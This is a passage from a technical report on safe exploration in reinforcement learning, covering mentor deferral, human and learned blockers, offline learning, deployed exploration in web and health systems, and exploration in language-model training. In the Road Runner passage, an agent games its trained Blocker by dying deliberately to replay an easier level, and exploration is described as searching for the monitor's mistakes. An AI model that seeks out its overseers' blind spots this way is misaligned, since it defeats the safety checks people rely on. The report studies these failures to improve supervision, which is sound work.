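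Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee as an alternative to the agents that, by their theorem, end up destroyed or incapacitated. At each step, Mentee either lets a mentor choose the action or follows the plan with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs. The mentor can be a person or a program and doesn't have to be good at the task, but the designers have to trust it not to cause a disaster.

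Mentee starts with a prior over possible environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. It defers to the mentor with probability

β = Σₘ Σₖ [1/(m²(m + 1))] · min(1, (η/m)·V(m, k)).

Here V(m, k) is the amount of information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps with the mentor. The number k runs from 0 to m − 1, and the designer chooses η. Because the formula includes recent values of V, β stays high long enough to give the mentor a chance to finish an m-step demonstration.

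Cohen and colleagues prove that β goes to zero. The priors contain finite uncertainty, so Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information in its lifetime, but it would gain an infinite amount if β kept returning to some fixed positive level. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, if Mentee's planning horizon is bounded, its expected future reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's would be. By then Mentee can accurately predict what following the mentor would earn, and it would detect if its own plans earned less.

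Like asymptotic optimality, this second guarantee judges the agent only from wherever it already is. A robot in the stairwell would still satisfy it.

Mentee could also fall while following its own plan. If it has the same beliefs about D as the Bayes-optimal robot that accepted a 10% risk of the stairwell, it will open D on any morning when it doesn't defer. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe.

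They included Mentee in the trap-filled grid test described earlier, with a mentor that avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and than all three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It could beat the mentor because the mentor made no effort to stay near the sources of reward, but its safety came from the mentor's knowledge of the traps.

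### An advisor who never enters a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes stronger assumptions about the advisor and gets a stronger result. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have a probability greater than some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The advisor can otherwise be poor. For example, in a building without traps, someone who picks among four doors at random meets both conditions for any ε below one quarter.

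Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's policy. It takes an action on its own only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor has some chance of taking that action. Otherwise it lets the advisor choose and observes the choice. This rule is slightly more permissive than the one Cohen and colleagues describe, in which the agent takes an action only if it has seen the advisor take it in the same state.

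This solves the problem of the two buildings, where D is a stairwell in one and delivers every parcel in the other. The robot can learn about D from the manager's choices without ever testing it. Suppose the manager never opens D in the first building and opens it on 20% of mornings in the second. A robot that wants to try D has to delegate, because it may be in the first building. If the manager opens D, the robot knows it is in the second. If she hasn't opened it after 20 delegations, the robot is unlikely to be in the second building, where there was only about a 1% chance of this happening.

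Kosoy proves that as the agent's planning horizon grows, its average reward approaches the best possible, not just the advisor's. The number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires about ten times as many. But the bound on regret worsens very quickly with the number of hypotheses. With four actions, ε at 0.1 and favourable assumptions about the constants, the bound becomes informative at a horizon of about 600 steps for two hypotheses and about 32 million for ten.

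### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent works in an environment with a finite number of states. Outside toy worlds, most agents rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, so they have to judge whether advice about one situation applies to another. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem in a model where each action carries some risk of irreparable harm. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. It never observes how risky an action was. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus the agent's own chance.

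They assume *local generalisation*, meaning advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the agent follows advice that the mentor gave for another situation, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the range of situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help in the others.

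For example, suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps spread evenly across 10,000 sections. It has no advice for at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but over all of them the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. It then mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help if the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. Both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero as the period gets longer. However, the agent becomes only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build the application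 if no reliably safe mentor exists.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improve the bound on the number of questions and extend the result to reward. If n numbers describe each situation, the agent asks on the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

questions in T steps. The table shows what share of steps this is if all constants are ignored.

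| Numbers describing a situation | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The regret bound grows at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and makes every decision, so a robot in the stairwell is compared with a manager who is still delivering parcels. Mentee's guarantee does not make this comparison.

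The agent also asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps, to give its learning algorithm a fair sample of the mentor's choices. These random requests take the mentor's time but do not put the agent in danger.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation. That is still a major open problem. If the robot mistakes door D for a door like B, it won't ask for help.

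### A person who blocks dangerous actions

If a person watches everything the agent does, the agent doesn't have to decide when to ask for help. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. A person watched each game in slow motion for about four and a half hours and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each replaced action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and supervise the agent for the rest of training.

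Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some:

- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen;
- in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers;
- in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level.

Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

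In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, which is easier than the second. An earlier version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until the Coyote killed it. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing similar. Saunders and colleagues point out that random exploration here amounts to a search for the Blocker's mistakes. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

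They also tested agents that received large penalties but had no Blocker, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently.

The method's main limitation is the amount of human labour, which is

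(time per observation) × (observations per attempted catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed for training).

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per attempt. The time was this short because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. An agent that had already learned to avoid most of them would attempt one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent needs about 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

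The experiment also included only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. The manager could stop the robot at door D, but would be too late if they saw the danger only after it had gone through. Cohen and colleagues say blocking is better than deferring if the supervisor can recognise risky actions, because it interferes less with the agent. They prefer deferring in complex environments, where a mentor might never take a dangerous sequence of actions yet not recognise it as dangerous.

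*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) says the experiment trained agents "without a single catastrophe", but this is true of only two of the three games. Later work on robots has relied more on takeovers, in which a person steers the robot out of trouble and the robot learns from the correction. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such systems. One, HIL-SERL, adds the person's corrections to the robot's training data. Another, RLIF, treats the start of each takeover as a negative reward, so the person's corrections don't have to be nearly optimal.

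In most of these systems, a person must watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* gives that job to a second learning agent, which also chooses the corrections and decides when to return control. A person can still take over if the second agent fails. This saves labour, but when the second agent misses a danger, the person who has to catch it may no longer be watching closely.

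### Practising in a simulator

In a simulator, the robot can fall down the stairwell repeatedly without damage. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) uses such practice to teach an agent which situations are risky. The agent first spends 4,000 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid with a moving obstacle, where it takes random actions 60% of the time and collisions do no harm. The researchers label the states that led to a collision within two steps and train a classifier to recognise them. On a new grid, the agent explores as usual until the classifier detects a risky state. A hand-written safe policy then makes the agent wait or move out of the obstacle's path.

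They tested this on three new 15 × 15 grids, with 2,000 episodes per run, 20 runs per grid and ε at 0.2. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in a collision.

| Grid | Q-learning, ε-greedy | Q-learning, with classifier | SARSA, ε-greedy | SARSA, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

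The agents with the classifier also reached the goal more often. But on the first grid, Q-learning with the classifier still had about 124 collisions per run, compared with 574 without it. The comparison favours the new method, because only the safe policy could use the "do nothing" action. The ordinary agents could not wait for the obstacle to pass, so some of the improvement may come from the extra action rather than the classifier.

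The new grids had the same kind of obstacle as the practice grid. Entezami and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to build a suitable practice environment for many real tasks. Saunders and colleagues made a similar point in 2017 about tasks that involve people. These tasks are the most critical for safety, and people are especially hard to simulate because they change their strategies in response to the agent.

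Training can also make a simulator's errors matter more. Suppose a building has 20 doors that all deliver 60% of parcels, and the simulator's figure for each door has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The door that looks best in the simulator will appear to deliver about 79% on average. A robot that trains there will choose that door because its simulated delivery rate is too high. If door D is a trap but the simulator shows it as an ordinary door that delivers every parcel, the robot will learn to take D and will fall on its first real morning. Without the simulator, the robot might not have opened D at random for weeks.

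### Copying a demonstrator

A robot can also start by imitating someone who does the task well. If the manager takes B every morning and the robot copies her, it delivers 80% of parcels from its first day and has no reason to try D. Saunders and colleagues expect a policy learned this way to be much safer at the start than a random one. They say this is not enough, because any difference between the person's behaviour and the robot's copy can lead to unsafe actions, and later reinforcement learning can bring dangerous behaviour back.

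Small differences add up in longer tasks. If a copied policy has a 1% chance of departing from the demonstration at each step, it has a 63% chance of departing at least once in 100 steps. The robot may then be somewhere the demonstrator never went, with no example of what to do next. A skilled driver's demonstrations, for instance, may contain no recovery from a skid.

One remedy is DAgger, in which the expert says what to do in the states that the learner itself reaches. In a variant, HG-DAgger, a supervisor decides when to take over. These methods fill the gaps in the demonstrations, but the learner has to get into unfamiliar states first, so someone has to be ready to get it out.

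### Learning from old records

Learning offline from old data creates no new danger during training, because the agent takes no actions while it learns. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with such data could greatly reduce the number of questions their agent has to ask. However, an agent that learns offline can't check any of its conclusions before it starts work.

Suppose an earlier robot's log contains 600 trips through A with 360 deliveries, 400 trips through B with 320, and two trips through another door, E, both successful. The averages are 60%, 80% and 100%. A robot that picks the door with the highest average will choose E. Like the robot that trained in the simulator, it is choosing the door most likely to be overrated.

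The usual remedy is *pessimism*. The robot subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each average, whereas the upper-confidence rule adds one. With the 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality, √(1.5/n), the scores are 0.55 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.13 for E, so the robot chooses B. An online agent can be optimistic about E because a few bad trials would correct its estimate, but an offline agent has to choose before it can run any trials.

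Pessimism works well only if the log covers a good policy. If the log has 995 trips through A and only five through B, four of them successful, B's score is 0.25 and A's is 0.56. The robot will then choose A, and if it never updates its estimates, it will lose 0.2 deliveries a day, like the greedy robot. About 27 trips through B would have been enough to change its choice. The log has to cover the best door well enough, though not every door, and a coverage coefficient measures how well it does so. This requirement is hard to meet in longer tasks. On the 20-step chain, a log of random actions would almost never contain a complete run to the end, so in practice the data would have to come from someone who already knew the way.

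Records of accidents are especially useful for safety. Entezami and colleagues mention an algorithm called Recovery RL, which uses offline data to identify dangerous zones before the agent starts learning its task. But if the data come from the real world, someone or something has already entered those zones. A log can show where door D leads only if an earlier robot went through it. If the owners kept logs only from robots that came back, D would not appear in them. A pessimistic robot would still avoid D, but it would also avoid a good door that had no data.

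## What has random exploration yielded and cost in deployed systems?

By 2008, Yahoo was showing randomly chosen news articles to some of its visitors, and many websites, advertisers and medical researchers have since run systems that explore. Logs from these systems can be used to evaluate other policies, as long as the logs include the probability of each action.

### Estimating a policy that nobody ran

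Suppose half of the robot's parcels are light and half are heavy, and when it takes door B it delivers 90% of the light ones and 70% of the heavy ones. If it always took B, it would deliver 80% of its parcels. The robot has a log of 1,000 mornings, on which it took B with probability 10% when the parcel was light and 50% when it was heavy.

| Parcel | Mornings | Trips through B | Deliveries through B | Each delivery counts as | Weighted deliveries |
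|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 500 | 50 | 45 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 450 |
| heavy | 500 | 250 | 175 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 350 |

The plain average for B is 220 deliveries in 300 trips, or 73%, which is too low because B got mostly heavy parcels. *Inverse-propensity weighting* divides each reward by the probability of choosing the action that produced it. The weighted total is 800 deliveries in 1,000 mornings, which gives the correct rate of 80%.

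For any policy π and a log of N records, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ r/p,

where r is the reward, p is the logged probability, and the sum includes only the records in which π would have taken the same action. The estimate is right on average because an action with probability p turns up in a fraction p of the relevant records, and dividing by p cancels this out.

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, a system that uses this method to explore, log and learn for other applications. An ordinary A/B test runs two policies on separate shares of the traffic, so every policy needs new traffic. With one exploration log, developers can evaluate a whole list of policies, and the amount of data they need grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

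The method fails for actions with probability zero. If the robot had never taken B with a heavy parcel, the log would contain 450 weighted deliveries for light parcels and nothing for heavy ones. The true rate for "always B" could then be anything from 45% to 95%.

Very small probabilities make the estimate noisy. Suppose B delivers 80% of parcels and the log covers 10,000 mornings. The standard error is 1 percentage point if the robot took B with probability 50%, 3 points at 10%, and 28 points at 0.1%. In the last case, the robot took B about ten times and each delivery counts as a thousand. The estimate then has an 18% chance of exceeding 100%.

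A common remedy is to discard records whose weights exceed a limit, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) shows how to bound the bias and separates two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from having too small a sample, and collecting more of the same data reduces it. The second arises when the policy under study often does things that the logged system rarely did. More of the same data then helps little, and the system has to explore differently.

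The logged probability also has to be the probability of the logged action. On the news site MSN, editors sometimes override the system's choice, and a typical log then records the article the editors chose with the probability of the article the system chose. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated this error in 10% of the training records, the estimated performance of the resulting policy was off by a factor of three.

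### News and advertising

In May 2009 Yahoo filled the main slot on its front page with random articles for a sample of page views. One week produced about 36 million records. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) explain how to use such a log to test algorithms that learn as they go. The evaluator keeps only the records in which the new algorithm picks the article that the visitor saw. With 20 equally likely articles, it would keep one record in 20. Li and colleagues compared the evaluator's results with live tests of several algorithms and found the results accurate.

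*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) used this log to estimate how many clicks are lost to exploration. It divided traffic into a learning part, where an algorithm explores, and a deployment part, which always shows the article that currently looks best. The figures are clicks per view, as a multiple of the rate for purely random choice.

| Algorithm | Deployment part | Learning part |
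|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| upper-confidence | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| upper-confidence, using visitors' features | 1.80 | 1.65 |

ε-greedy and the upper-confidence method learned equally good policies, but visitors in the learning group clicked 17% less under ε-greedy and only 2% less under the upper-confidence method. The largest loss came from collecting the log, because visitors who saw purely random articles clicked 37% less than they would have under the policy that ε-greedy learned.

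Some sites have accepted that drawback for short periods. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) uses data from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, which spent seven days showing items picked uniformly at random to 1.37 million visitors.

Randomising within a narrow range does much less harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* reports a five-week test on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which covered 22 million result pages. Bing uses thresholds to decide whether ads appear in the prominent positions or in the sidebar. In the test, it multiplied these thresholds by a random number that averaged 1 and stayed between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. The researchers used the logged data from this test to estimate the effect of lowering the thresholds by 18%. Their estimate closely matched the effect measured on a second group of pages, where Bing did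 lower them.

A third group of pages, without randomisation, served as a baseline for measuring its effects. Randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent ads per page but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue. This is one of the few deployments with a direct measurement of the losses from random action. The losses were small, but the estimates quickly became uncertain outside the range Bing had explored, so they were informative only about settings close to the usual one.

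MSN explored far more, using the Decision Service to choose the top article for parts of its homepage with an ε-greedy policy and ε set to 33%. In a two-week test against the editors' own ordering, clicks rose by more than 25% in one part of the page and by 5.3% in another that gets ten times the traffic. Measures of longer-term use, such as visits per user, held steady or improved, and in early 2016 MSN made the system its default for logged-in users. Random choices did little harm here because editors had already approved every article on the list. But the test didn't include a system that explored less, so it doesn't show whether 33% was too much.

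An agent that recommends news may have to keep exploring because its policy can become outdated within days. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data. It got 73% as many clicks as a freshly trained policy the next day, and 46% as many the day after that.

Some operators reserve a permanent share of traffic for comparisons. The platform in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) keeps 10% of its traffic on six fixed advertising settings and lets a learning algorithm choose the settings for the other 90%.

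Published results probably overstate the gains from exploration. Agarwal and colleagues write that failures with such systems typically go unpublished, and that their own and other teams' failures motivated their work.

### New videos, songs and pictures

A recommender that favours whatever has done well before passes over new items, just as the greedy robot passes over door B. Showing users new items tends to reduce engagement at first, and the benefit takes much longer to appear. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure that benefit on a short-video platform that serves billions of users.

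An ordinary A/B test misses much of the benefit of exploration, because once exploration has found a good video, the system can show it to the control group too. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users, so that each group saw only its own videos. The treatment group's system reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos, and stopped giving a video these slots once it had enough positive responses. Over three months, 48% more videos in the treatment group than in the control group went on to earn at least 10,000 further positive responses, and 54% more earned at least 10 million.

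Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger stock of good videos by hiding a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew as more videos were hidden and as the test went on. They infer that exploration raises satisfaction in the long run. This inference is plausible but indirect, since losing videos may hurt more than gaining them helps. They also acknowledge that the benefit could level off. In a more direct test, a form of Thompson sampling ran on 0.3% of traffic for six weeks. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

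Splitting the catalogue also has drawbacks. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) found that viewers whose system could draw on only 10% of creators engaged less with new posts than those whose system could draw on 70%. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rejected the design for the picture-sharing site Pinterest, partly for this reason. They instead showed one group of users only content from before the experiment began. A second group also got new content, with an equal amount removed at random to keep the comparison fair. The extra successful visits due to new content grew by 24% in North America between 2024 and 2025.

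Exploration accounted for only part of the rise in engagement with little-seen content on one Pinterest surface. Giving the ranking model better information about each item raised that engagement by 18.5%. A simple bonus for rarely shown items raised it by 3.1%, and a more elaborate bonus added another 5.3%. Better predictions may therefore meet much of the apparent need for exploration.

In *Breaking the Loop*, Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) found something similar on YouTube Music's homepage. They ran each method below for two weeks on millions of daily visitors. A dash means no statistically significant change.

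| Method | Engagement with new releases (1-day measure) | All homepage engagement | Variety of artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| boost recent releases | – | −0.28% | – |
| estimate uncertainty but don't use it in ranking | +5.32% | – | – |
| boost items with uncertain estimates | +7.75% | – | −0.95% |
| give uncertain items more weight in training | +4.33% | −0.40% | +0.17% |

Directed exploration may have contributed little to the gain from boosting uncertain items. In the row above that result, adding the part of the network that estimates uncertainty, without using its output to rank anything, produced more than two thirds of the gain. The margins of error of the two results also overlap. Ranganathan and colleagues can't fully explain why the addition alone helped so much, and they add that two weeks is too short to detect long-run effects on listeners.

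The share of traffic a system must devote to exploration depends on what the exploration is meant to find. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026), a platform tested new thumbnail images. A new thumbnail won 71.65% of the time with an initial exploration rate of 3%, and 71.73% of the time with a higher rate. However, at the 3% rate, developers could hardly see the exploration traffic on their dashboards and thought their images were not getting a fair trial.

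*Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) measures the loss in performance from using Thompson sampling to choose advertisements. Ranking ads by their average estimates improved results by 9.51%, while ranking them by Thompson sampling's random draws improved results by 8.14%, a difference of 1.37 percentage points. Because the comparison used a fixed log, the draws could not produce new knowledge, so the difference reflects the loss from exploring and none of the benefit.

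### Trials of health apps

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short bouts of physical activity. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes its first trial, in which 37 inactive adults used it for 42 days. At five times each day, the app had a fixed 30% chance of sending a suggestion, which comes to about 63 suggestions per person over the trial. The researchers used this data to set the starting beliefs of a learning algorithm for the next trial and to build a simulator for testing the algorithm.

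The designers of Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, had less data to start from. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), they had brushing records for 32 people over 28 days, but nobody in that study had received any messages, so the records contained no evidence about what messages do.

In the later HeartSteps trial and in Oralytics, a form of Thompson sampling sets the probability of sending a message, and the designers keep that probability away from zero and one. Researchers can then compare sending a message with not sending one in every kind of situation, and the algorithm can detect changes in a person's response. With limits of 20% and 80%, for example, no record would get a weight above 5, but a person who would benefit from every message would miss at least a fifth of them.

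*Did we personalize?* (2023) explains that HeartSteps also limits its random draws by sending nothing when that is the only ethical or feasible choice, such as when the user is driving.

These trials are tiny by web standards. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the main Oralytics trial had 70 participants for 70 days each. At two decisions a day, that is 9,800 decisions, a number MSN's homepage reaches within seconds. With so little data, an algorithm can seem to have learned one person's habits when it has only responded to chance variation. *Did we personalize?* proposes to check for this by running the algorithm on simulated users and counting how often chance alone produces the same pattern. For 91 HeartSteps users, researchers therefore had to ask whether the algorithm had personalised anything before asking whether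 personalising made people healthier.

### Cooling a data centre

Controllers for industrial machinery have less freedom to act randomly. In 2018 Nevena Lazic and colleagues at Google described a learning controller for the fans and water valves that cool a large data centre. The controller first explored by changing each setting in small random steps, within a range that engineers knew to be safe. After a few hours it had learned a simple model of the building, which it used to plan. It kept temperatures under control and ran more efficiently than the existing controllers.

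As with Bing's thresholds, the harm from exploration was tolerable because it stayed near settings that people already trusted. A dull article or an unwanted reminder also does little lasting harm. Designers have mostly kept random exploration out of settings where one wrong action would be irreversible, so deployed systems provide almost no evidence about its effects there.

### Who bears the cost?

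Showing a visitor a random article makes that visit slightly worse so that later visitors can see better articles. Participants in a clinical trial agree to a similar tradeoff beforehand, but website visitors usually don't know about it. In 2016 Sarah Bird, who had also worked on the Decision Service, and four co-authors argued that automated experiments on people raise ethical questions that the field had neglected. One difficulty is consent, because an exploring system chooses each treatment itself and experiments indefinitely, so there is no single study for a person to agree to or an ethics board to review.

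The case for random exploration is convincing when a website chooses from a list of approved news articles, because it has to show visitors something and an untested editorial choice is also a guess. The case is weaker for a treatment or a loan, where the person could lose a lot and might prefer the option with a known record.

Designers can spread the losses from random exploration across users. Yahoo and Bing randomised each page view separately, so a visitor who got a random page would probably get a normal one after refreshing the browser. But even when everyone has the same chance of getting a random action, people lose more from it if their best option is far better than the rest.

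Directed exploration can also expose a larger share of people in small groups to inferior options. Suppose a system needs 50 trials of an inferior option to rule it out for each group of users, and the groups respond too differently for the system to pool their data. The trials affect 5% of a group of 1,000 people but half of a group of 100.

In 2018 Manish Raghavan and colleagues showed that, in a standard model where rewards depend linearly on a user's features, the presence of a majority can lower a minority's rewards, and in a certain sense no algorithm can avoid this. They also found that the burden of exploration is unnecessary if users are varied enough for a greedy algorithm to succeed, as in the contextual bandits described earlier. Where users are less varied, giving up exploration may not help the minority, because a greedy system could settle on the option that suits most people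 and never learn that the smaller group needed a different one.

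## How do language-model agents explore, and where does the danger lie?

At each step, a language model chooses from around 100,000 *tokens* (words and pieces of words), far more options than the short list of articles MSN's homepage chooses from. A long answer takes thousands of steps. The network gives each possible next token a probability, and the program draws one at random according to these probabilities. This is a softmax policy in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Developers adjust the randomness with a setting called the temperature, which is 1/β in the softmax formula.

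ε-greedy would work badly here. If a model replaced just 1% of its tokens with uniformly random ones, a 1,000-token solution would contain about ten of them, and only one solution in 23,000 would contain none. Drawing from the model's own probabilities works because the model has already learned from a vast amount of text which tokens make sense together. A model that drew every token uniformly would produce any given ten-token sentence about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

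### Learning from several attempts

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt with others at the same problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful ones are 0.75 above average and the failed ones 0.25 below. GRPO rescales this difference to get the attempt's *advantage*.

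If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight more than 99% of the time. Random sampling is therefore useful only if the model already has a reasonable chance of solving the problem.

A language-model agent can also explore within a single task, for example by running a command, reading the error message and trying a different command. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout, and its record of what it has observed is the text of the session. An agent can be poor at this kind of exploration even if its developers sampled widely during training.

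In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested exploration within a task by describing multi-armed bandits to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in words. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it was told to reason step by step and given a program-generated summary of past results. In most other set-ups, the models often abandoned the best option for good after a few early rounds, just as the greedy robot gives up on door B.

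Those models are now obsolete, but Thomas Schmied and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models in 2025. The models often worked out correctly what a good exploring rule would do, but then took the greedy action. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning reduced their regret, and making them try every action at the start also helped. Gemma 2 is far behind the models of late 2026, so neither study is good evidence about how current agents explore.

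### Training reduces the model's randomness

During training, a model tends to lose the variety it needs to explore. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the entropy of the token probabilities drops sharply early in training unless developers intervene, and that performance then levels off. A summary on leonericsson's blog (2025) reports that, across eleven models and three training algorithms, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total, and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain in the same period.

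Cui and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a. Suppose a is 10 and b is 60. Performance is then about 33% at an entropy of 1, 43.5% at 0.5, and 50% at zero, and further training of the same kind would add nothing.

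*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains the drop in entropy as a feedback loop. Training makes successful tokens more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new successes, and reinforces an even narrower range of behaviour. Raising the probability of successful tokens lowers entropy only if those tokens were already likely, although the guide says it does so by definition. For example, if a model has two possible next tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, its entropy is 0.33. Raising the likely token to 95% lowers entropy to 0.20, while raising the unlikely one to 20% increases it to 0.50.

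Cui and colleagues' derivation shows that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage, that is, on how much the model already favours the tokens that do well. In their experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling.

Two proposed remedies limit updates for the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to their probabilities. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, as reported in *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the verl training software.

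| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Clip-Cov did slightly worse than plain GRPO on one benchmark, AMC, with both models, so the documentation's claim of improvements on every benchmark is true only of KL-Cov.

The clipping limit in the second row caps how far training can raise a token's probability before the model draws new samples. The usual limit is about 20%, so a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised the limit to 28% in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further. Entropy then increased during training instead of collapsing.

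Jin and colleagues also show that the fitted formula is not a general limit. They added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dipped and then recovered to around that level, while accuracy on a difficult mathematics test kept improving and surpassed the ordinary run's. Across seven benchmarks, entropy was mostly a poor guide to average accuracy, with correlations from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics, but one counterexample is enough to show that a model can improve without using up its entropy.

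Simply adding randomness doesn't work as well. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites findings that a higher sampling temperature delays the collapse without preventing it. According to Jin and colleagues, a plain entropy bonus is hard to set because a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy shoot up. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes this to the huge number of possible tokens and the length of the outputs, and recommends applying the bonus selectively.

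One way to target randomness is to add it where the model's entropy is already high, meaning that its probability is spread over many possible next words. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that connect steps in an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks its own work. Rare solutions also tended to coincide with high entropy. These are correlations, so adding randomness at such points would not necessarily produce more good solutions.

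### Can training find solutions that the base model could not?

In games such as Go, reinforcement learning has discovered strategies that no person taught the program. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether it does something similar for language models. They compared trained models with their *base models*, the versions before reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

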